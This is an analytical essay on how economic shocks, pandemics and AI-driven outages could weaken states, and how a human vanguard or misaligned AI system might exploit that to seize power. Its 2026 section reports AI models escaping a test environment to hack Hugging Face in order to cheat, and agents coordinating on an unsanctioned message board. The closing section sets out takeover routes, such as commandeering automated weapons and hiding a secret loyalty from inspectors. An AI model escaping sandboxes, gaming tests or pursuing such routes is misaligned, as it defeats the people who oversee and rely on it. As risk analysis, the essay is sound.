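Britain came closer than either country to losing control of part of its armed forces over money. In September 1931 its government announced pay cuts of up to a quarter for some of the lowest-paid sailors. Crews at Invergordon, a naval base in Scotland, refused to put to sea. Investors panicked, and Britain left the gold standard within a week. But the sailors wanted their pay and had no plan to replace the government. The mutiny ended after two days, and the government limited the cut to 10 percent.

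Servicemen in a rich country may disobey within days of learning of a pay cut, and the government can usually end the disobedience by paying them. A state that can still borrow will probably put soldiers' wages ahead of most other spending, though a payment system outage could stop those wages even when the state has the money.

### When a revolt pays

The best-known economic model of revolt is in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001). In the model, a rich elite rules, and the poor have no vote but can threaten revolution. The threat is strongest in a crisis such as a recession, when the poor have less to lose.

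A book that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2006 has a simple version. Let a country's total income be 1. The rich receive a share θ (theta), which leaves the poor with 1 − θ. A revolt would destroy a share μ (mu) of income, and the poor would then divide everything left, 1 − μ. They are better off revolting if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Suppose the rich receive 0.4 of the country's income and the poor receive 0.6. In an ordinary year, a revolt would destroy 0.6 of that income and leave the poor with 0.4, so they would have no reason to revolt. In a crisis, when factories are already idle, a revolt might destroy only 0.3 and leave the poor with 0.7, more than the 0.6 they receive without one.

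The rich could match this by handing over 0.1. But Acemoglu and Robinson explain that the threat of revolution is often temporary, so a concession this year doesn't guarantee one next year. If the crisis lasts one year and the poor look ten years ahead, revolting now would give them 0.7 a year, or 7 in total. Even if the rich gave up all of this year's income and then went back to keeping 0.4 a year, the poor would get only 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The rich have to offer something that lasts. In the model they offer the vote, because a majority that can vote can keep taxing the rich after the crisis. Fearon's rising state had the same difficulty making a promise its rival could believe.

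Democracy then creates a different danger, because rich people who dislike the taxes may support a coup. This half of the model may be more relevant to countries where most people can already vote. If AI made a few owners extremely rich, the majority could vote to tax them heavily, giving the owners more reason to want to end democracy. But they would be wealthy insiders, very different from a vanguard.

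Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects that the model ignores the problem of collective action. One extra rebel hardly changes a revolt's chances but may go to prison or be shot, and people who stay at home also benefit if the revolt succeeds. A revolt that would help nearly everyone may therefore attract nobody. This objection seems right, so θ > μ shows when a crowd would have something to gain but doesn't predict that one will form.

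The calculation is different again for a vanguard. Its members expect to govern, so taking power could be worth it to them even if it ruined the country. With μ at 0.6, they would still control the remaining 0.4. Small groups are held back by their poor chances of success, which unemployment improves only if it changes what soldiers do.

### What automation does to the sum

Automation could push both numbers up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. The other 40 percent is a rough guide to θ, although many workers own some shares and many rich people earn salaries. If AI cut labour's share to 30 percent and the owners of capital kept the difference, θ would rise to 0.7. Automated police and surveillance could raise μ by making a revolt longer and more destructive. The table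 adds these two cases to the example, with an invented value of 0.8 for μ under automated policing.

| Situation | θ | μ | Poor without a revolt | Poor after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Crisis | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Ordinary year after automation | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The same, with automated policing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

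In practice, better policing would mostly lower a revolt's chance of success, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose that the poor lose another 0.1 in punishment if a revolt fails. In the crisis example, they would gain 0.1 if it succeeded, so they need a chance of success above 50 percent. If automation has raised θ to 0.7 while μ is 0.3, they would gain 0.4, and any chance above 20 percent is enough. But if automated police could defeat 95 percent of revolts, the poor could expect to lose more than they gained by revolting.

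A government would be in most danger if many people had lost their jobs while its police and soldiers were still human. The job losses could plausibly come first, since AI has so far been much better at office work than at patrolling a street. However, surveillance mostly involves sorting through messages and video, which AI already does well, so the danger might not last long.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

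Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could then permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system planning to take over. Governments treat their citizens reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did most of that, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if elections continued.

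They compare states in this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. A rentier government can use that income to keep powerful families and the army loyal, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

The second part of the argument concerns the security forces. A government that depends on human soldiers and police cannot do too much harm to them or to the communities they come from, and automated forces would remove much of this protection. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it grew, which would take away revolution as a last resort.

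If this is right, automation would eventually make it much harder for a human vanguard to overthrow a state, because there would be no garrison to win over.

The history of oil states only partly supports this. In 2011, as revolts spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's government promised its people about $130 billion in new spending, and the monarchy survived. But the Shah of Iran fell in 1979 and Muammar Gaddafi fell in Libya in 2011 despite their oil revenue, though NATO's air forces helped Gaddafi's opponents. Oil money may make a government less responsive to its people without making it safe from them. All these governments also relied on human soldiers, so their histories can't show what happens when machines replace soldiers.

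*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on reasoning and analogy, and gives no probability or date. Its argument also depends on AI replacing human labour on a scale far beyond anything in the employment figures for 2026. But it does show a problem with treating mass unemployment mainly as a source of revolution. Automation that protected a government from its citizens would also make it dependent on the AI systems that collected its taxes, watched its streets and directed its weapons. If those systems were misaligned, citizens too weak to overthrow the government would also be unable to take back control of the state.

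## Whether pandemics could open the way

A pandemic puts people out of work and reduces government revenue, as automation might. It could also weaken a state by causing soldiers, police and officials to fall ill or stay away from work. And people may turn against a government that lets too many die, or one that confines them to their homes to prevent deaths.

The usual example of an epidemic leading to revolt is Paris in 1832, where cholera killed about 20,000 of the city's 650,000 people, many of them poor workers in the crowded centre. That June, after the funeral of a popular general who had died in the epidemic, crowds put up barricades and fought the king's troops. Barrett, Chen and Li (2021), in *COVID's Long Shadow*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, wrote that the epidemic had contributed to the revolt by heightening class tensions. Ten months later, Barrett and Chen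 (2021) were more doubtful in *Social Repercussions of Pandemics*. They counted at least nine violent or unconstitutional changes of power in France between 1790 and 1879, so a revolt soon after an outbreak could easily be a coincidence. The 1832 revolt also failed, because the army stayed loyal and crushed it within two days.

### Unrest after epidemics

Barrett and Chen used counts of international press articles about protests and riots to identify large episodes of unrest in 130 countries since 1985. A country had such an episode in about 1 percent of months. After an epidemic, the monthly chance fell by about 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth, and on average it was still lower four years later. Floods, storms, droughts and earthquakes had no consistent effect. This suggests that unrest falls because people avoid crowds when a disease is spreading, or because governments ban gatherings.

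The result held when Barrett and Chen used epidemics in neighbouring countries to predict a country's own, much as Ponticelli and Voth had done with budget cuts. By this estimate, the risk of unrest fell by about 2.5 percentage points. That is more than the average risk itself, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Barrett and Chen found a similar pattern in daily data from the Covid-19 pandemic. Unrest was 55 percent less likely on the day of a country's first confirmed case than before the pandemic, though this result is only just distinguishable from chance. The evidence that lockdowns reduced unrest is stronger.

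Saadi Sedik and Xu (2020) found in *A Vicious Cycle*, another IMF study, that unrest rises later. They followed 133 countries from 2001 to 2018 through outbreaks of SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika. They measured unrest with a civil disorder score from 0 to 4, which began to rise about 14 months after an outbreak and peaked at around 24 months. Five years after an outbreak, the score was 0.1 points higher in one model and 0.5 points higher in another that allowed unrest, slow growth and inequality to make each other worse.

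Disease may explain only a small part of this. Swine flu reached 148 countries, far more than the other four outbreaks, so the results depend heavily on what happened after 2009. That was also the worst year of the global financial crisis, and the Arab uprisings began less than two years later. The main models allow for lasting differences between countries but not for years that were bad almost everywhere, so the effects estimated for a fairly mild flu could be those of the financial crash.

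Cordell, Wood and Wright (2023), in *Disease and Dissent*, compared provinces instead of whole countries. They matched provinces in 60 African and Latin American countries that had an epidemic between 1990 and 2017 with similar provinces that didn't. Demonstrations and riots were 17 percent more likely if the epidemic killed 10 to 99 people, and 18 percent more likely if it killed 100 to 999. If it killed 1,000 or more, they were 12 percent less likely, although this decrease could be due to chance. Cordell and colleagues think that a deadlier disease makes people angrier but also makes it harder and more dangerous for them to gather.

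The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the international press may never report a riot over a local quarantine, and a lockdown may provoke local riots but still keep a national movement off the streets. However, none of the studies includes a count of governments that fell, and an additional riot in one province does little to make an army stop fighting.

### The influenza of 1918

Illness alone probably cannot break an army, since the 1918 influenza pandemic did not. *Concurrent Conflicts* (Chorba and Breedlove, 2018) reports that the virus infected about a third of the world's population and killed between 20 and 100 million people. It was unusually deadly for young adults, and *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that armed forces always had higher infection rates than civilians of the same country.

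Between 20 and 40 percent of American soldiers and sailors caught the 1918 influenza. *Combating an invisible enemy* puts the army's deaths from influenza at more than 56,000, compared with 53,402 in combat. Wever and van Bergen (2014), in *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, put the influenza deaths at about 45,000. Yet the army kept fighting during the deadliest wave, when 1.2 million American troops took part in the Meuse-Argonne offensive.

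Germany's forces did collapse that autumn, but influenza struck both sides, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them collapsed. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* blames the failure of Germany's last great offensive on an outbreak in June that affected about half a million of its soldiers. The timing doesn't fit well, because the offensive had begun in March and its two largest attacks had stalled by the end of April. Influenza more likely made a tired army even more tired. 1914-1918-online's *Influenza Pandemic* notes that historians of the war mostly ignored the disease or dismissed it as having little relevance, though the article concludes that the war and the pandemic were closely linked.

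Civilian deaths did not bring governments down either. Michels (2010) estimates in *Die Spanische Grippe 1918/19* that 320,000 to 350,000 people died in Germany, about half a percent of the population. According to *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, about 17 million died in India, which was roughly one person in twenty. British rule in India lasted another 29 years. When protests spread in April 1919 over a law allowing detention without trial, soldiers in Amritsar obeyed an order to fire on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds of people.

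### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola outbreak that began in 2014 struck much weaker states. Liberia and Sierra Leone had ended long civil wars only about a decade earlier, and Guinea had been through a coup in 2008. The three countries had more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths. According to Maffioli (2018), Liberia's government did little until foreign aid arrived, and then sent too much of its help to villages where the vote was close. In August 2014 the government sealed off West Point, a poor district of the capital, and residents fought with soldiers and police.

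*Epidemics and Conflict* (2022) found that Ebola increased civil violence and that the effect lasted for years after the outbreak. An earlier version, which Saadi Sedik and Xu cite, put the increase at more than 40 percent after one year. The government's response made a large difference. New health facilities reduced violence, whereas blockades increased it, but only among groups that already mistrusted the state.

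Researchers disagree about how the Ebola outbreak affected trust. In *Ebola and State Legitimacy*, Flückiger, Ludwig and Onder (2019) found that people in harder-hit areas came to trust the authorities more, especially where the response was strong. Cannonier (2025) found that trust fell among people in Sierra Leone who had been exposed to the outbreak.

All three governments survived. Voters later replaced the ruling parties in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Guinea's president stayed in office until his own special forces overthrew him in September 2021, five years after the outbreak ended. So even a weak state can survive a frightening epidemic. But these states had a lot of help, including billions of dollars in aid, American and British troops, and UN peacekeepers who were already in Liberia. In a severe pandemic, the countries that sent this help would need it themselves.

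### Covid-19 and the African coups

Soldiers overthrew several African governments while Covid-19 was spreading or soon afterwards. Global Challenges' *"An Epidemic of Coups d'État" in Africa* (2024) dates the wave from the August 2020 coup in Mali to August 2023. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, examined the eleven attempts up to November 2022, seven of which succeeded. They found little evidence that the disease, or anger at how governments handled it, had directly triggered any of them.

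The pandemic may have contributed to coups indirectly, since it caused Africa's worst recession in half a century. Mali is the most plausible case. Lockdowns and unemployment had made a bad economy worse, and tens of thousands of people protested for months before officers detained the president. But the protesters also complained about corruption, a disputed election and the government's weakness against Islamist insurgents. Mali had also had a coup in 2012, after soldiers lost patience with the government's handling of a different rebellion.

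A country's history of coup attempts is a much better guide than the pandemic to where the coups happened. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that 7 of the 33 countries with a coup attempt in the previous fifteen years had another between 2020 and 2022, compared with 2 of the other 162. Covid-19 reached almost all 195 countries. Coup leaders in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023 justified their coups by citing their governments' failure against insurgents, according to Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa*.

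Africa had fewer coups in 2020 than in the years around it, and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council suggests that lockdowns prevented coups that year. This is hard to believe without more evidence, because Africa had no coup attempts in 2018, when there were no lockdowns, and lockdowns do little to separate officers who live in the same barracks.

The pandemic probably helped bring down Sri Lanka's president in 2022. The loss of foreign tourists, together with tax cuts and heavy debts, left the country unable to pay for fuel and medicine. Crowds stormed the president's residence that July, and he fled abroad. But the crowds were largely unarmed, and parliament chose his successor.

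### Has disease ever handed a state to an armed group?

No modern government seems to have fallen to an armed group because of disease. The closest cases are the Spanish conquests in the Americas. *When Systems Fail* (Jensen 2020) includes the diseases that Europeans brought there among its examples of catastrophic collapse, but argues that a system usually collapses only when several things fail at once. The Inca empire fits that pattern. In the 1520s an epidemic, perhaps of smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. If the epidemic did kill the emperor and his heir, disease caused the split in the elite that helped Pizarro's small force win.

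Many of the Spaniards were already immune to smallpox, which gave them another advantage. A human vanguard could rarely count on escaping a new disease that was killing its opponents' soldiers. An AI system couldn't catch the disease, but it would still be in trouble if the people who ran its power stations did.

### Emergency powers

Pandemics can also make governments stronger, at least for a while. Weekly marches had forced out Algeria's president in 2019 and were still going on when Covid-19 arrived. The movement suspended them in March 2020, and the authorities used the lull to arrest activists. Many governments gained powers that year to ban gatherings, impose curfews and track people's phones.

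These measures are less useful against a small armed group than against a crowd, and they can themselves provoke protests. Cordell and colleagues mention Kenya, where hundreds of people protested after police used lethal force to impose a curfew. The calming effect may also be brief, since Barrett and Chen could detect it for only about a week after a lockdown ended. Some damage to governments may take longer to show. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that people in democracies lost faith in their political systems but not in one another.

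Governments also need enough healthy police and soldiers to enforce emergency powers. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, so governments rarely ran short. A disease that killed at least as many working-age people as influenza did in 1918 would make shortages more likely.

### Engineered pandemics

Such a disease might come from a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI systems that help researchers analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Models have become far more capable since then.

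It seems reasonable to think that AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely, whether the culprit is a person or a misaligned AI system, but it is hard to estimate by how much. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and thinks AI may increase all three. As a made-up example, if AI raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The Federation's summary gives no probability. An attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, and AI could also help to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

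History is a poor guide to what would happen to governments in a pandemic that killed 20 or 30 percent of the population. The disaster database that Barrett and Chen used lists 1,235 epidemics since 1990, which killed an average of 164 people each. Cordell and colleagues' most severe category starts at 1,000 deaths. Even the 1918 influenza killed at most about 6 percent of the world's population. It would be unsafe to extend these results to a much deadlier pandemic, especially because the effect on unrest seems to change direction even within the range that Cordell and colleagues studied.

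A state might also cope fairly well up to some level of illness and then fail quickly. Suppose supplying a capital city takes five specialist teams, and each has a 90 percent chance of having enough healthy staff on any given day. If those chances are independent, all five teams can work on 59 percent of days. If each team's chance drops to 70 percent, they can all work on only 17 percent of days. Real cities have reserves and can improvise, but they depend on far more than five such teams.

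The Black Death is the best-known case of deaths on this scale in Europe. It killed perhaps a third to a half of the population in the middle of the fourteenth century, and most kingdoms survived. England's government issued new laws to hold down wages while the plague was still spreading, and the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 came a generation later and failed. This is some reason to think states are more resilient than they seem. But medieval kingdoms did not depend on electricity, water or payment systems, which could fail in a modern state that lost as many of the people who run it.

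## Whether disruption caused by AI could open the way

Electricity, water and payment systems can also fail when their staff are healthy, and AI adds new causes of failure. Automated systems may break down in conditions their developers didn't foresee, as in the cascade Christiano describes. AI also makes it easier for criminals and spies to attack computers, and for anyone to spread false information. A power-seeking AI system might be able to use this disruption even though most of it, unlike deliberate sabotage or propaganda, would not be part of a plan to take power.

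Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. They define control more broadly than most writers on AI do, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A government that can't restore the water supply has therefore lost some control, even if it could still switch off every AI system in the country. Governments lose some control in this sense quite often, and usually regain it. For a vanguard to benefit, the disruption would have to be long and widespread enough to change what soldiers do.

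### How one failure spreads

At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a set limit, to protect their equipment. Many plants did this as designed, but each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for those that remained. Within seconds Spain had lost more than half its supply, and both countries' grids collapsed. The cascade resembled Granovetter's army of 100 units, with voltage limits in place of soldiers' thresholds.

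Telephones failed more slowly. Many mobile phone masts had batteries that lasted only a few hours, so coverage got worse during the afternoon. Banks' computers kept running on generators, but shops could not take cards without electricity and a working connection. Most cash machines were not working either, so people could buy only what they had the cash for.

Failures can also disrupt the services needed to repair them. Generators need diesel, and someone has to order it, pay for it and pump it into a lorry. Engineers restarting a grid must talk to power stations hundreds of kilometres apart, so grid operators usually have their own communication lines with separate power.

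Backups matter because they limit how many further failures each failure causes. If that number is *r* on average, one initial failure leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … failures in total, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or above, the cascade can continue until little is left to fail. Batteries and generators keep *r* low for a few hours or days, but *r* rises as they run out, so longer outages tend to spread more widely.

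### What would make automated systems fail together

Engineers normally protect important services with several systems that can do the same job. If three systems each fail on one day in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if all three run the same software, and it has a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000, they will fail together about once every three years.

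AI could make the second situation more common, because a few companies supply the leading models and thousands of other businesses build on them. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake when given the same unusual input. Models from different companies may also share some mistakes, since their training data overlap.

Customers can also lose access to a model that still works. In June 2026 President Donald Trump blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them down in response, according to Euronews' *Five Eyes warn of cyber threat ‘within months’* (2026). Everyone who had built a service on either model without a substitute ready lost that service on the same day.

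Even systems with nothing in common can fail together if they react to one another. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of American share futures led other trading programs to sell, and share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading of one important contract stopped the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. Pausing a hospital or a power grid would do much more harm than pausing a market, so the equivalent safeguard there is usually a person who can take over by hand. Fewer people will know how to do that if AI systems do the work every day.

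### Three outages and their political effects

The three best-known outages of recent years give some idea of how much disruption a rich state can take, though AI did not cause any of them.

| | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Iberian blackout, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A pipeline carrying nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | Electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal |
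| Duration | Five days until restart | Hours to days for most users; about ten days for nearly all | Up to about 18 hours |
| Losses | $4.4 million ransom, about half its value recovered; fuel shortages | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | About €1.6 billion in Spain, by an employers' estimate; several deaths |
| Political effect | Emergency transport rules; new security rules for pipelines | Hearing in Congress | Arguments over blame; both governments survived |

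The Colonial attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The ransomware hit the company's accounts and billing, and the company itself then shut the pipeline. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) suggests that the company may not have planned well enough to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand. Drivers made the shortage worse by filling their tanks early, and emptied petrol stations even in parts of Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, seemed alarmed by the attention and announced that they wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

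CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software runs in the core of its customers' operating systems. On 19 July 2024 it automatically sent those customers' computers a faulty file that made them crash each time they started. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer usually couldn't download the repair, so someone had to fix it by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many British doctors lost access to patients' records. The failure affected less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, and most organisations could carry on with other machines or with paper.

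Portugal held a parliamentary election less than three weeks after its blackout, which gave voters an early chance to punish the government, but the governing alliance gained seats. During the blackout, Spain sent tens of thousands of police onto the streets, and they met little disorder. Many people remember the evening as oddly pleasant, with neighbours sitting outside around battery-powered radios.

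None of these outages brought a state close to collapse, and neither have larger ones. In July 2012, a grid failure in India cut power to areas where more than 600 million people lived, and the government stayed in office until it lost an election in 2014.

### How long and how broad an outage would have to be

Venezuela better shows what happens when a government is already in trouble. On 7 March 2019 most of the country lost power, and large areas had little or none for most of a week. Nicolás Maduro held the presidency, but the United States and dozens of other governments recognised Juan Guaidó, who led the national assembly, as the rightful president. Patients died in hospitals without working equipment, and looters stripped hundreds of businesses in Maracaibo, the second-largest city. The army stayed with Maduro. On 30 April Guaidó appeared near an air base in the capital with a small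 group of soldiers and called on the rest of the army to join him. Few did, and the rising soon collapsed. A contested presidency and a long blackout didn't bring down the government, even with an alternative leader ready to take over.

Parts of Puerto Rico, a United States territory, had no electricity for nearly eleven months after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. Researchers later estimated that almost 3,000 more people than normal died in the months after the storm. Mass protests forced out the governor, Ricardo Rosselló, in 2019, though leaked messages between him and his aides set off the protests. His successor took office under the constitution. Puerto Rico also received food, engineers and soldiers from the rest of the United States.

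These cases are a poor guide to a much broader failure, mainly because they involved outside help that might not be available. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which still had power. The Small Wars Journal essay warns that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once, so that each would have to look after itself. Repair crews and spare parts would also run short. Replacing a large transformer, a machine that changes the voltage on the grid, can take a year or more.

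No great power has lost most of its electricity for even a week since it came to depend on computers, so past outages are weak evidence of what would happen if one did, especially if its neighbours also lost power. Hospitals often keep only enough generator fuel for two to four days, and shops hold only a few days' food. By the second week, a government might have to choose between using its soldiers to distribute supplies and using them to protect itself.

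A shorter outage might be enough if it cut the government off from its armed forces. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. A president who couldn't find out which units were loyal, or send them orders, would be in trouble on the first day. Armies plan for this with radios and satellite links that don't depend on the public network, so an ordinary blackout probably wouldn't cut them off, but a fault in military software might, because different units often use the same systems.

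Losing the payroll system would take longer to have an effect, if it had one. Canada's federal government introduced an automated payroll system, Phoenix, in 2016, and by the middle of the following year more than 150,000 employees were waiting for their pay to be corrected. Some had received nothing for weeks. The government made emergency payments, and its staff kept turning up for work. However, they were civil servants in peacetime who were not being asked to risk their lives.

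A very long blackout would also be a problem for an AI system that wanted to exploit it, because data centres' backup generators need fuel deliveries.

### False information

False information can cause a shortage or a panic even if every machine is working, as the drivers in Florida showed when they filled their tanks. The effect is usually brief if people can check what they have heard. In May 2023 a fake picture, probably made with AI, seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. Share prices dipped, then recovered within minutes after officials said there had been no explosion.

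False reports are harder to check when the phones are down. During the Iberian blackout, news outlets around the world blamed a rare atmospheric phenomenon and cited Portugal's grid operator, which denied having said so. That mistake had few consequences, but a false report during a revolt that regiments were changing sides could be far more dangerous, since it could start real desertions. False information could also help the government, as the story that Lenin was a German agent did in July 1917.

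AI can produce such reports cheaply, in any voice, and in large numbers. But soldiers know this, and an officer who has seen many fake videos may not believe a real one of his president fleeing the country. This disbelief could slow a collapse. It could also stop a government from proving that it was still in charge, if officers no longer believed a broadcast showing the president alive and well. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect would be stronger.

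### What the official warnings said

Two official warnings in 2026 received a lot of attention, partly because some news reports made them sound more dramatic than they were.

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June the heads of their cyber security agencies published a short statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They told company boards and executives, their main audience, to install security updates faster, replace old systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach, and admitted that none of this advice is new. The worst outcome they named was "major operational and financial crises", and they did not mention the fall of a government.

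Euronews reported that models capable of "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses" were only months away. Regan's CNN article, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, referred to attacks that could overwhelm the defences of both. Neither reading is far-fetched, since governments use the same software as companies. But the agencies had predicted when the capabilities of attackers and defenders would change, and the news reports presented this as a prediction of when attacks on governments would succeed.

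China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of six risks from AI in an article published on 13 September in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints the list. He warns first that "hostile forces" will use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and set people against each other, which he calls a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. The other five risks are cyberattacks, spying, foreign control of key technology, problems for public administration and changes in warfare.

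Chen was therefore mostly worried about people misusing AI. His six risks do not include an AI system seeking power for itself. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) presents AI itself as the threat in its headline, but the text explains that Chen meant its use by adversaries. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) goes further and reports a warning that AI could end the party's rule. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a much calmer account of Chen's article.

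The News International exaggerated, but it didn't invent the connection to the party. When Chinese officials talk about political security, they chiefly mean the Communist Party's hold on power. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a translation with commentary, Cowhig (2026) also takes the threat to include the party's governing position. Still, Chen runs the ministry that hunts foreign spies, so he has an interest in presenting AI as a weapon of foreign enemies. His article is good evidence of what worries the Chinese leadership, but much weaker evidence that such campaigns could bring it down.

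Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen emphasised other dangers, but a day later China's internet regulator published guidance that lists loss of control among the main risks of AI.

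### What AI disrupted in 2026

Some of the months the Five Eyes agencies were referring to have passed. Martin wrote in September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June but that cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

AI systems also caused incidents that no human attacker had planned. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had done it to cheat on the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they gained access to some internal datasets and several of the passwords and digital keys that its services use. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords and keys. It found no sign of changes to the models and data it offers to the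 public.

Hugging Face detected the attack partly with its own AI. When it tried to investigate, safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the records, because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. In a wider emergency, many defenders could be blocked in the same way at once, and not all of them would have a substitute ready.

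The incident led Anthropic to check its own tests. Small Wars Journal reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These break-ins took up people's time and embarrassed the owners of the systems, but did not stop any essential service.

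In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. An attacker who used such a weakness might interrupt services, though finding one doesn't interrupt any.

Weak cryptography could cause simultaneous failures of a kind that past outages did not. Banks, telephone companies and governments in many countries use the same few cryptographic methods, and computers rely on them to check that a software update comes from its maker. Someone who could defeat that check could send a destructive update to millions of machines, much as CrowdStrike did by accident. The machines' owners would have no safe way to tell a repair from another attack.

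Power stations and payment networks may need years to replace weak cryptography, because some of their equipment is decades old and hard to update. Attackers might get a capable model sooner than that. Small Wars Journal reports that Chinese models that anyone can download and modify reached abilities like those of Claude Mythos soon after its release.

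## What an AI system could do with a weakened state

When the Bolsheviks seized power in October 1917, they had armed people, an organisation to direct them, a cause that soldiers and workers shared, and a presence in the capital. An AI system trying to seize power from a similarly weakened state would have some of these from the start, and would have to obtain the others or do without them.

Organisation would probably be the easiest. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system, if the system was as efficient as a human brain. AI agents have already organised themselves without permission. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and that about 700 joined the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone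 Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in the same summer, groups of agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. But the agents mostly aimed to learn how OpenAI scored a test, which is very different from aiming to govern. Their groups also kept getting wiped out and starting again, much like the young rebel groups that Lewis traced in Uganda.

An AI system has no cause of its own that would bring a crowd onto the streets, but it could back a party, a general or a protest movement that people already supported. The Bolsheviks partly relied on borrowed support of this kind when they acted in the Soviet's name. An AI system also might not need people in the capital if the ministries there already used it. The Bolsheviks had to send men to occupy Petrograd's telephone exchange, but a system that already routed the calls might not have to send anyone.

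Armed people would be the hardest thing for an AI system to replace. It might take control of automated weapons, find people to fight or give orders on its behalf, or receive authority from a government that needed its help.

### Taking control of automated forces

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* covers automated forces in the most detail, but the plotters it considers are human, mainly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Its main concern, which Kulveit and colleagues share, is that rulers with automated forces would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order.

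Forethought describes four ways AI could lead to a coup. An army might deploy autonomous weapons that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. A developer might give the weapons a secret loyalty that the army's tests don't find. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might seize them. Or a small group might use AI to build its own force in secret. Only this last route doesn't require the army to have already deployed autonomous weapons.

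Secret loyalty is the easiest to apply to a misaligned AI. A system that secretly pursued its own goals would be as hard for an inspector to detect as one that secretly served its developer's chief executive, because both would behave well until they had a chance to act. Hacking would work much the same way for an AI system as for a person. Machines that obey one leader would be less useful to a misaligned AI, unless it could imitate the leader or control the computers that relayed the orders. Forethought also mentions that human plotters might stage a successful coup with AI that only appears loyal to them, then lose power to it.

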